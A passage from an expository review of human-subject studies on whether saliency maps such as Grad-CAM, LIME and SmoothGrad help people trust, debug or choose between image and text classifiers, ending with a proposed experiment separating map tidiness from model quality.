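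A heatmap that closely fits the object may do little to raise a viewer's confidence in the model's prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In some of them, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the network's prediction and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. For Grad-CAM, the confidence ratings had a near-zero correlation with three localisation scores, which measure how much of the heatmap falls on the object.

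This is compatible with the findings on fit, because the two groups of researchers asked different questions. Participants in HIVE had to judge whether a prediction was right, and in a photograph of a single bird, the heatmap for the wrong species may cover the bird just as well as the heatmap for the right one. Participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions about birds and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Kim, Meister and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, a tendency to read an explanation as support for the answer it accompanies. However, the study had no comparison group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging. It is therefore unclear how much of the belief came from the heatmaps and how much from a general readiness to accept a computer's answer.

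### When each person sees only one kind of map

In larger experiments with separate groups, the heatmap had much less influence. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess the age of a person in a photograph. Most participants also saw a prediction, always from the same network, and some of these also saw one of three kinds of heatmap. The real maps, made with Integrated Gradients, showed what the network relied on, mainly the eyes and lines on the face. The spurious maps came from another network, which the researchers had trained on pictures whose background brightness gave away the age, and often marked the background as well as the face. The random maps were blobs near the edge of the picture. After the task, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

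| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 | – |
| The same with a real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same with a spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same with a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The predictions helped, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The random maps scored only 0.66 points lower than the real ones. This may be partly because the question combined how easy the explanations were to understand with whether they seemed reasonable. A map that highlights a blob on the wall can be easy to understand without seeming reasonable.

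Chu and colleagues measured trust separately, by how close participants' guesses came to the network's prediction. Compared with showing predictions alone, adding spurious or random maps did not significantly reduce trust, even when the prediction was poor. Some participants noticed the maps were odd but decided this did not matter. One wrote that the network had done badly at recognising the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

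The experiment does not rule out an effect. Within its margins of error, random maps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the prediction, and real maps could have moved them up to 1.08 years closer. Chu and colleagues noted that effects of that size would be 30–40% of the usual gap between guess and prediction. They also told another group nothing about how the network worked, but introduced it as "Pat", with a cartoon robot and a reminder that Pat isn't perfect. That group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as for people who saw the real heatmaps.

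Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested people whose background was closer to a developer's. The 166 participants in their analysis had degrees in information or communication technology. Each saw maps of the same ResNet-50 made with Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation, because they thought human vision favours edges over surfaces. But they found no significant difference between the groups in satisfaction with the explanations, trust in the maps or trust in the network. On a five-point scale, average trust in the network was 3.22 in the Grad-CAM group and within 0.05 of that in the other two. Again, the margins of error are wide enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, of about a third of a point in either direction.

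Participants trusted a network explained by Guided Backpropagation as much as one explained by Grad-CAM, even though Guided Backpropagation had failed the original randomization test. They could not have detected this failure from the maps.

One difference in design may explain why the small studies found clear preferences and the large ones did not. In the Grad-CAM++ and LEGO studies, viewers compared two maps side by side. The participants of Chu and colleagues and of Kares and colleagues saw only one kind of map throughout, so they had no tidier alternative to compare it with. Kares and colleagues note that their results conflict with an earlier study, whose participants preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. They suggest this is because the earlier study asked people to rank the methods, while they used an eight-item questionnaire. If comparison brings out the preference, a developer choosing between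 two heatmaps is more likely to be influenced by it than a doctor who only ever sees one kind.

### When the explanation does change trust

Explanations in words have produced larger effects, probably because readers can check them against what they know. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) used software that marks tweets as offensive or harmless and highlights four words in each, like a small saliency map. Some participants saw highlights on the words that had decided the software's answer, some saw them on random words, and others saw no highlights. All participants labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled them again with the software's answers in view. The analysis covered 286 people and three models of very different accuracy. Accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did, but the highlights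 also affected trust in one and the same model.

When a model was right 76% of the time, people's average reported trust was 2.6 out of 5 both without highlights and with the true ones, but 2.2 with random ones. Random highlights lowered trust here, unlike the random blobs in the age experiment, possibly because readers could see that the highlighted words were irrelevant and that the model got three or four of the 15 tweets wrong. People guessing ages couldn't see the network's mistakes as clearly.

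When a model was right 97% of the time, people reported trusting it most without any highlights, at 3.0 compared with 2.7 for either kind. Yet Papenmeier and colleagues found that people who saw no highlights were the least likely to give up a correct label of their own for the model's incorrect one. They did so in only 6% of possible cases, compared with 17% with random highlights and 36% with true highlights. These percentages rest on few cases, because there were about 30 people per group and the accurate model gave each of them only about one chance to make this error. With the model that was right 76% of the time, the three figures were nearly equal, at 11–13%. The researchers wanted further validation of the measure. If the finding holds up, an explanation can make people adopt more of a model's errors even while they report trusting it less.

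The largest change in trust comes from a study of written rules. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They showed each of 41 law students, all somewhat familiar with bail decisions, either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, then asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

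| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the features students wanted | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | 70% |
| Explanation with only the features students wanted | 88% |

The wanted features were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. All three explanations agreed with the model's predictions in 97–99% of cases, so how closely they matched the model can't explain the differences in trust. Each group had only about ten students, but a gap between 9.1% and 88% is too wide to dismiss as chance. The reasons students gave were also mostly about race and gender. In a follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations of the model interactively, and only one trusted the model.

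These explanations were all tidy lists of rules, but they differed in plausibility. A heatmap gives viewers less information for judging plausibility, because a warm patch on a face shows where the evidence lies but not whether the network used the person's age, gender or expression. This missing information may be one reason heatmaps have changed trust less in experiments. It also means that a heatmap can easily leave out the fact that would have made a viewer object.

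### Feeling helped and being helped

People can also find an explanation useful when it doesn't help them. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues tested this in *Why do These Match?* (2019), using networks that judge how well two images go together. Participants saw an image and two candidates, and guessed which candidate the network scored as the better match. Some saw a saliency map from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and measures how the network's score changes. Others saw an attribute that explained the match, such as "golden" or "striped", or saw both the map and the attribute. The study used one set of fashion images and one set of animal images.

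| Explanation | Fashion: correct guesses | Fashion: found it helpful | Animals: correct guesses | Animals: found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random map | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Saliency map | 56.7% | 100% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Attribute | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Saliency map and attribute | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

On fashion items, everyone who saw the saliency maps found them helpful, yet they guessed worse than people who had no explanation. The most accurate group found its explanations less helpful than any other group did, except the one with random maps. Plummer and colleagues suggested that viewers had misunderstood why the highlighted regions mattered to the network's output. On animals, by contrast, people guessed better with the saliency maps. Only 59 people took part, about eight for each of the seven versions,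 so either difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Hardly anyone found the random maps helpful, so the answers about helpfulness were not arbitrary, but they were a poor guide to which explanation worked best.

Kares and colleagues found a similar gap with more people. After reading the instructions and trying two examples, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. They then estimated the network's accuracy on 12 kinds of object and predicted which further photographs it would classify correctly. Their predictions were wrong 37–40% of the time, not much better than chance. Grad-CAM users did best, with accuracy estimates off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. The groups' trust and satisfaction did not reflect this difference.

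Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how the researchers displayed it. They laid the Grad-CAM colours over the photograph, while the LIME maps showed the photograph only faintly and the Guided Backpropagation maps left it out. All participants could see the original photograph just above the map, but the Grad-CAM group did not have to match the map to it themselves.

Tidier maps did not consistently help people judge the network. Kares and colleagues also used entropy to measure how concise each map was. For kinds of object with more concise maps, people's estimates of the network's accuracy were better in the Guided Backpropagation group but worse in the Grad-CAM group. In both groups, estimates were better for kinds of object whose maps fell more squarely on the object, whereas HIVE found a near-zero correlation. However, the comparison covers only 12 kinds of object, and some of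 these may have been easier to judge.

In the main task of HIVE, participants saw four possible answers for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps for birds, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%, so the heatmaps gave almost no help in the cases where a person would most need to overrule the network.

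Participants still valued explanations highly. Across the HIVE studies, they would on average have switched to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. After the task, they rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 on average, but this fell to 3.5 when the researchers showed them how well they had done. Several participants wrote that they had scored lower than they expected, and none wrote that they had scored higher.

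## Experiments in which people choose between models by their explanations

The developer with the two foxes has to choose between two networks. Since 2016, several groups of researchers have given people similar choices, using photographs and text.

### Two networks that give the same answers

Selvaraju and colleagues reported one such test in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. They compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older network, after fine-tuning both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of everyday objects. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 out of 100, compared with 69.20 for AlexNet. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so participants could not identify the better network from its answers.

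Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 paid online workers the label and a map from each of two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, in varying order, and asked them to compare the networks' reliability. A rating of +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, +1 slightly more reliable and 0 equally reliable, while negative ratings favoured AlexNet. The average was +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. They concluded that their maps can help people trust the model that generalises better. In a shorter version of the paper, they wrote that workers who saw Guided Grad-CAM rated VGG-16 as clearly more reliable, although 1.27 is much closer to "slightly".

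The workers favoured the better network, VGG-16, but the experiment compared only one pair of networks, and adding more workers would not fix that. If the workers had chosen between the maps for reasons unrelated to accuracy, they would still have had an even chance of favouring the better network. Because the better-looking maps always came from the better network, the experiment cannot show whether people recognised the better network or just liked cleaner pictures.

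Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both failed the randomization tests two years later, so it is hard to see how their maps could have shown the workers that one network had learned more than another. The workers may instead have seen a difference in architecture. Nobody has tested this inference on these two networks, but it has some support. VGG-16's first filters cover 3 by 3 pixels, or 27 numbers across three colours, whereas AlexNet's cover 11 by 11 pixels, or 363 numbers, and move four pixels at a time. In the analysis by Nie and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation redraws small patches of the photograph well and large ones badly, so an untrained VGG-16 might produce a crisper picture than an untrained AlexNet.

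The inference could be wrong. Yona and Greenfeld found that training can change what Guided Backpropagation shows, and Guided Grad-CAM includes a Grad-CAM map, which responds to the weights and could account for the extra 0.27. An inexpensive control would help test the inference: researchers could show workers maps from untrained copies of both networks and ask the same question. If workers still favored VGG-16 by about a point, the original result would have had little to do with learning.

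Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, extended the comparison to five networks. Users saw two maps of the same photograph, made with LIME or SmoothGrad for two networks picked at random, and did not know which networks they were. The map they preferred earned its network three points and the other network none, and each got one point for a tie. The average scores were:

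| Network | Average score |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 1.715 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.625 |
| VGG-16 | 1.585 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.170 |
| AlexNet | 0.840 |

AlexNet, which ranked last, labelled 57.5% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 78.1% for DenseNet-161, which ranked first. Li and colleagues asked which map revealed more of the network's reasoning, not which network was better, so the scores rank the maps. The pattern still looks like the Grad-CAM result on a larger scale, but the five networks also differ in architecture, so the earlier problem remains.

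A separate analysis in the same paper, without human judges, helps explain why choosing a model by its maps could often work. Li and colleagues fine-tuned 85 networks to recognise bird species and measured how well each network's maps matched the birds' outlines. The correlation between this match and the network's accuracy was 0.93 for LIME and 0.92 for SmoothGrad. If two of these networks were very different, the one whose maps fitted the birds better would usually be the more accurate.

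The rule is less useful for networks of similar quality. The most accurate bird classifier, at 83.4%, had a match of 0.613 with LIME, while DPN-131 had a better match, 0.643, but an accuracy of only 80.0%. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues also scored each network by how closely its LIME maps resembled the combined map of all the networks. This score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy across 81 networks, but there was no positive correlation among the 16 members of the ResNet family. A developer choosing between checkpoints or variants of one architecture faces a comparison like the one within the ResNet family, without a much weaker candidate such as AlexNet.

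### Choosing between models that read text

With text, researchers can make every explanation look the same. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The researchers trained one on the original posts and the other on posts from which they had deleted many words that would not help classify text from other sources, such as author names and parts of the message headers. They tested both on posts from the same newsgroups and on 819 web pages about each subject.

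| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer going by the usual test score would have chosen the worse classifier. Online workers with a basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, judged which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each worker saw up to six posts, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, side by side. The test had four versions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler procedure that deletes the most influential words until the classifier's answer changes, and the posts were either random or chosen to cover the words that mattered most to the classifiers. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, and they did best with LIME and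 the chosen posts.

This experiment is the clearest success for choosing a model by its explanations. People could tell that an author's name is a poor reason to call a post atheist. Tidiness doesn't explain their choice, because both classifiers' explanations were short lists of words in the same format. The result also depended on how the researchers made the better classifier. They removed the words that a sensible reader would object to, so the more plausible classifier of the pair was bound to generalise better.

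A simulation in the same paper tested many more pairs of models, but without human participants. The researchers added ten meaningless features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could use it as a shortcut. In the final test data, it appeared in 10% of both. The researchers kept training pairs of models until the two models' accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other on the validation data but at least 5 points apart on the test data. A simulated user distrusted every meaningless feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the model that relied on them less. Over 800 runs, this worked better with LIME than with the simpler procedure. The simulated user always recognized meaningless features, which people looking at heatmaps can't be expected to do.

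González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, suspected that earlier experiments of this kind were too easy. In those experiments, one model agreed with common sense and the other plainly did not, so people could choose correctly by preferring whatever matched their own beliefs. Such a preference reflects belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. González and colleagues therefore added a comparison in which both models were fairly sensible.

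Their models answered a question by marking a span of words in a passage from Wikipedia. The strong model was BERT, a language model, trained on a standard set of questions. The medium model was a smaller version of BERT that scored about 20 points lower on a 100-point scale. The weak model was BERT trained to mark the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurred. Workers saw two copies of a passage, each with one model's ten most important words highlighted, and chose the model they thought would do better in practice. Forty-eight people judged 30 examples each, with about 12 people for each of the four combinations below.

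| Comparison | Correct choices with gradients | Correct choices with Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Strong against weak | 89% | 95% |
| Strong against medium | 85% | 52% |

With Integrated Gradients, people almost always picked the better model when one model behaved absurdly, but did no better than chance when both behaved sensibly, even though the 20-point gap between the models was large. The researchers also asked how the worse model would fail. In the harder comparison, half of the comments on Integrated Gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for gradients.

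González and colleagues left open whether Integrated Gradients was the more faithful of the two methods. If it was, people made worse choices because the explanations accurately reflected models whose reasons looked odd. It is also unclear what the workers were judging. The most important words often include the answer itself, so a worker could have compared the answers and ignored the rest. In the easy comparison, 70–80% of the comments were generic remarks, such as that one model was probably wrong, which fits this reading.

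### People who build models

The workers in these experiments were not developers, but for *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning. They excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. They trained two copies of the same network, ResNet-18, to detect buses and trains. One learned from correct labels. The other was given pictures of cars, vans and trucks as positive examples, so it became a car detector. Because the architecture was the same, any difference between the maps had to come from training. The researchers deliberately made the mistake extreme to give the maps the best chance of showing it.

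Participants first studied 32 photographs with both models' predictions and confidence, then answered 15 questions. In three, they chose which model a company should use at a station if its priority was to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed vehicles. In each of the other 12, they saw a new photograph and chose the model more likely to classify it correctly. One group saw no saliency maps. The others saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or "oracle" maps, either with the 32 examples only or with the questions as well.

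Im and colleagues drew the oracle maps by rule, rather than generating them from a network, to reveal the correct answer. If a model detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular region if there was no vehicle. If the model detected nothing, its map highlighted some other object. When the two models agreed, both maps highlighted the same object, but more brightly for the more confident model. A third picture showed the difference between the two maps. Anyone who worked out these rules could get every photograph right, so the oracle group was meant to show the most that a saliency map could achieve.

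People without maps were right 67.8% of the time. The other groups scored as follows:

| Type of map | With the examples only | With examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of the six groups differed significantly from the group without maps. The closest was the group that saw SmoothGrad maps while answering, which scored 19 points lower and did no better than guessing. The p-value was 0.010, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in a hundred such comparisons. Because there were six comparisons, the significance threshold was 0.05 divided by 6, or 0.0083. Even the oracle maps' gain of 8 points was far from significant (p = 0.249).

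The evidence that SmoothGrad did harm is weaker than the p-value suggests. There were only about six people in each group. The figure of 67.8% corresponds to 61 correct answers out of 90, and 48.9% to 44 out of 90. A standard test that treats these as 180 independent answers gives exactly the published p-value. But the answers came from 12 people, and someone who has misunderstood one model will probably get several questions wrong. If each person answers $m$ questions and the correlation between one person's answers is $\rho$, the variance of a group's average grows by a factor of

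$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 15 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.4, and the p-value rises to about 0.10. Another reason for caution is that the group shown SmoothGrad maps only with the examples did best, scoring 31 points higher than the group shown them with the questions too. People may learn from such maps but be distracted by them later, or groups of five or six people may simply vary that much. The study also cannot rule out a useful benefit, because the margin of error for each group was around 10 points either way.

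Participants' own descriptions show that the maps left room for conflicting and mistaken readings. In the group that saw SmoothGrad throughout, one person wrote that model B "usually deems less pixels are important" than model A, while another thought that B gave weight to more points and that A was more focused. They disagreed even about which model had the more compact maps. A participant who had seen oracle maps with the examples decided that one model "looks for long horizontal smears", which was not among the rules.

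Im and colleagues reported that explanations still helped people describe the models. This was true of the oracle maps in the task above, with which 5 of 12 people noticed the false alarms on cars, compared with 1 of 6 without maps. With the real maps, only 3 of 24 noticed them. In a further task, participants had to predict whether a single model would change its answer when part of the photograph was blurred. The simplest pattern was that blurring never changed the answer if the model had found no bus or train. Without maps, 5 of 6 people described this pattern, but only 3 of 24 did so after seeing SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. A gap this wide would occur by chance about once in 500 times. The comparison relies on a single group of six and on the researchers' reading of free-text answers, but it counts each person as one observation, unlike the result for choosing models. People with maps mostly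 wrote about the individual pictures and may have overlooked the predictions.

Im and colleagues considered seven methods and chose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM because their maps had few separate highlights and little noise and still focused on vehicles, so untidy maps can't explain the lack of benefit.

### Would you sell this model?

Another kind of experiment tests whether people can use a model's maps to recognize that it should be rejected. In a well-known example, the LIME paper deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing maps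 that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

The maps probably helped, because a patch of snow is an obviously bad reason to call a dog a wolf. But no group looked at the same photographs twice without maps, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway when the researchers repeated the question. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so a student who became suspicious of every network after seeing its heatmap would have counted as a success.

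Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, added the good classifier. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning, and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and maps, four breeds at a time. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for customers and gave a reason. All the models used the same architecture, ResNet-50, in five conditions:

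- a normal network that recognised ten breeds
- a network whose final layer had random weights
- a network trained on shuffled labels
- a network trained on photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees
- the normal network, applied to breeds it had never seen

Participants firmly rejected the models that had a random final layer, were trained on shuffled labels or were shown unfamiliar breeds. For the model trained on shuffled labels, the average rating was 1.31 with SmoothGrad and 1.94 with Integrated Gradients. Participants mostly cited the wrong labels as their reason, and rarely the maps. They could recognize breeds such as beagles, so they could see that the labels were wrong without the maps. Adebayo and colleagues noted that this may not hold for tasks in which people have no expertise. In *Towards Benchmarking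 the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) made the related criticism that defects like a random layer cause wrong predictions, so ordinary accuracy figures are enough to detect them.

For the model with fixed backgrounds, the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so its labels showed little sign of a problem and the maps were the main evidence of one. The model's average ratings depended heavily on the method used to produce the maps.

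| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Trained on fixed backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, people rated the normal model at least 1.5 points higher than the flawed model, which had learned the backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the flawed model slightly higher. The networks and their answers were the same, so changing the saliency method was enough to remove the preference for the normal model. This is possibly because the Integrated Gradients maps used a black baseline, which brings the photograph's outlines into the map. A viewer may then see a dog in the flawed model's map even though that model ignored the dog, and may see background clutter in the normal model's map.

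Even with the better methods, some participants were willing to recommend the flawed model. For all three methods, most participants said the flawed model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but they rejected it less firmly than the models that gave wrong answers.

This study combines several models with several kinds of map, so it comes closest to separating the look of a map from the quality of the model. It still doesn't isolate the effect of tidiness, because switching from SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients changes both how noisy the map is and which parts of the photograph it highlights.

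### Newer studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use more careful controls, but they have not repeated the original choice between two networks. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers from their explanations. To measure whether people understood the explanations, the study used images for which only someone who did could choose correctly. It also assumed that a good model relies on several kinds of distinguishing features. It acknowledged that explanations do not always reflect how a model works or contain information that helps people choose. A high score in such a test means that people can apply that assumption when it holds, but the test cannot show how often it holds because the images were specially selected.

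In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions, including those of a network biased in the same way as the one that mistook snow for wolves. During training, one group saw real explanations and another saw none. A third group saw a map computed without the network, which marked whatever stands out in the photograph. Such a map can look reasonable, but people who saw it were worse at predicting the classifier than people who saw no map. The third group also controls for the possibility that any benefit of real explanations comes from people paying more attention when they have something extra to look at.

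*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) kept the saliency method fixed and varied the model. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision saw raw gradient maps for 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10. Each image came with maps from three networks: one trained in the ordinary way, one trained adversarially, and one trained adversarially with an added smoothing step inside the network. The students rated whether each map was sufficient to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They then saw all three maps side by side and picked the most comprehensible one.

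This design removes a weakness of the 2016 test, because the researchers varied how the networks were trained instead of comparing AlexNet with VGG-16. But they asked students about trust and comprehension, questions with no right or wrong answers. Trusting the network with the smoothest map is a good choice only if that network is better at the task, and adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. To find out whether the preference is a mistake, researchers would have to ask which network will do better on new data and check the answers.

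### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies varied the tidiness of the maps independently of the quality of the models. An experiment that did so would show people one good and one bad model side by side and ask which would do better on new data. The good model would have the tidier maps in half of the pairs, and the bad model would have them in the other half.

Such an experiment can take most of its design from earlier work. The models should share an architecture and have nearly equal validation accuracy but perform differently on new data, like the pairs in the LIME simulation. A reliable way to produce such pairs is to plant a shortcut in one model's training data. Idahl and colleagues recommend confirming that the model has learned the shortcut by checking that it does much worse on the original data. They also recommend shortcuts that could occur naturally. In one example,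 they deleted every negative film review that contained the word "movie". A model trained on the remaining reviews was right only 47.5% of the time on test reviews containing that word. However, fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected, so people who looked at a few random examples would probably never see the fault. The photographs shown to participants therefore need to be chosen as carefully as the models.

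Researchers could vary tidiness by computing one set of saliency values per model, using a method that responds to the weights, and changing only the rendering. A speckled version and a smooth version would highlight the same regions with the same total strength. Comparing two saliency methods instead would bring back the difficulty with Integrated Gradients in the study of dog breeds. The experiment would also need many pairs of models, because with one pair, a quirk of either network could decide the result, as may have happened in 2016.

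Let $p_{\text{tidy}}$ be the share of people who choose the better model when it has the tidier maps, and $p_{\text{messy}}$ the share who choose it when it has the messier ones. Two simple quantities then separate the influences on the choice:

$$\text{effect of quality} = \frac{p_{\text{tidy}} + p_{\text{messy}}}{2} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of tidiness} = \frac{p_{\text{tidy}} - p_{\text{messy}}}{2}$$

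The Grad-CAM test measured approximately how often people choose the better model when its maps are tidier. It did not test what they choose when the worse model has the tidier maps. The hypothetical figures below assume that 80% of people choose correctly in the first case, and show how much the interpretation of that result depends on the untested case.

| Better model has the tidier maps | Better model has the messier maps | Effect of quality | Effect of tidiness |
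|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30 points | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 30 points |

If each person made a single choice, telling the first two rows apart would take about 40 people in each half of the experiment, more than six times the size of the groups in the study by Im and colleagues. Distinguishing 80% from 70% would take nearly 300 in each half.

A result like the first row would mean that people see something in the maps that distinguishes good models from bad ones, and the developer could keep comparing foxes with some confidence. The second row would mean that the maps contain useful information but that their appearance influences people just as much. Developers could then improve their choices by smoothing every model's maps by the same amount, and should expect to be right about 65% of the time. The third row would mean that people pick the tidier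 picture. The 2016 result would then not be evidence that they can recognise a better network, and any change that smoothed a bad model's maps would make people more likely to choose it. A result near 50% in both halves would match the study of bus and train detectors, and would suggest that developers should spend their time on test data instead.

The answer may well depend on where the shortcut lies, so the experiment should include some shortcuts in the background and some inside the object. Snow behind a husky is easy to see in a heatmap, whether the map is speckled or smooth. A network that distinguishes doctors from nurses by hairstyle highlights the person's head, as a viewer might expect. If people chose well in the first case and at random in the second, their judgment would be useful only for catching models that rely on the wrong part of the image.

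## How researchers use clean heatmaps as evidence for their models

The participants in these experiments judged networks that someone else had trained. Researchers who make heatmaps of their own network usually want the network to do well, and they can choose which heatmaps to show. Published papers show how researchers use heatmaps as evidence, and interviews and surveys record what developers say they do. There is much less evidence about what happens when a developer picks a model.

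### Maps as evidence in published papers

Babiker and Goebel (2017) state the link between tidy maps and good networks most plainly, in the workshop paper *Using KL-divergence to focus Deep Visual Explanation*. They proposed a saliency method and tried it on VGG-16 and AlexNet, the pair that Selvaraju and colleagues had used. The maps for VGG-16, the more reliable network, highlighted a smaller area. They concluded from a single figure, with maps from these two networks, that "the better the accuracy the better the visualization interpretation".

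The formula for the method raises a further doubt. Let $x_i$ be the feature maps of a convolutional layer and $\alpha_j$ a set of weights that the method derives from the network's label scores. The paper defines the heatmap by the double sum on the left, which can be rearranged:

$$\sum_i \sum_j x_i\,|\alpha_j| = \Big(\sum_j |\alpha_j|\Big)\sum_i x_i$$

Every feature map gets the same weight, so the label scores change only the heatmap's overall brightness, which the software then normalises. If the software followed the formula, the heatmap showed where the layer was active, regardless of which label the network chose. A smaller bright area would then not be evidence of how VGG-16 reached its answers.

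Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) gave saliency maps a smaller role in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*. They trained an encoder, a network that condenses an image into a short list of numbers, to keep as much information as possible when an attacker slightly alters the image. A separate classifier then learned to label CIFAR-10 images from those numbers. When the classifier was also trained to resist attacks, it correctly labelled 31.5% of attacked images with the new encoder and 15.1% with a standard one. The researchers then compared saliency maps by eye, found the new encoder's maps "much less noisy and more interpretable", and counted this as further support for their training method. The accuracy test already supported their claim without the maps. They had a reason to look at the maps, since earlier work had linked robustness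 to maps that resemble the image, at least in some synthetic settings.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) ranked three detectors by their explanations. The researchers compared each detector's maps for 15 images with maps from a copy of the detector that had random weights, and scored the difference on six visual criteria. A detector lost points if, for example, the random copy's map traced edges or contained a checkerboard pattern.

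| Detector | Visual score | Reported accuracy (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 53.0% |
| SSD512 | 5 | 46.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 or 5, depending on the saliency method | 54.4% |

The paper calls EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three detectors, but not the most accurate. Faster R-CNN scored worst on the visual criteria and had the highest reported accuracy, although the accuracy figures come from different test images. The ranking also partly reflects design, because EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs. Guided Backpropagation therefore discards nothing and works like the raw gradient, which does respond to the weights. The researchers acknowledged that a detector may still be explainable even if a few methods fail on it.

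Newer papers still use maps as supporting evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) interpreted its maps as showing what a classifier sees, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared training methods partly by asking students how much a network's maps made them trust it.

Researchers who propose a saliency method show neat maps of an accurate network as evidence that the method works, while those who propose a network show neat maps from a popular method as evidence that the network works. Each argument assumes the other's conclusion, and Babiker and Goebel made both in the same short paper. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, quote an earlier warning that the quality of a heatmap depends on the classifier's performance as well as on the algorithm that draws it. This gives researchers some basis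 for judging a model by its maps, but a map alone cannot show whether its quality is due to the classifier or the algorithm.

### How rarely researchers test what they read into a map

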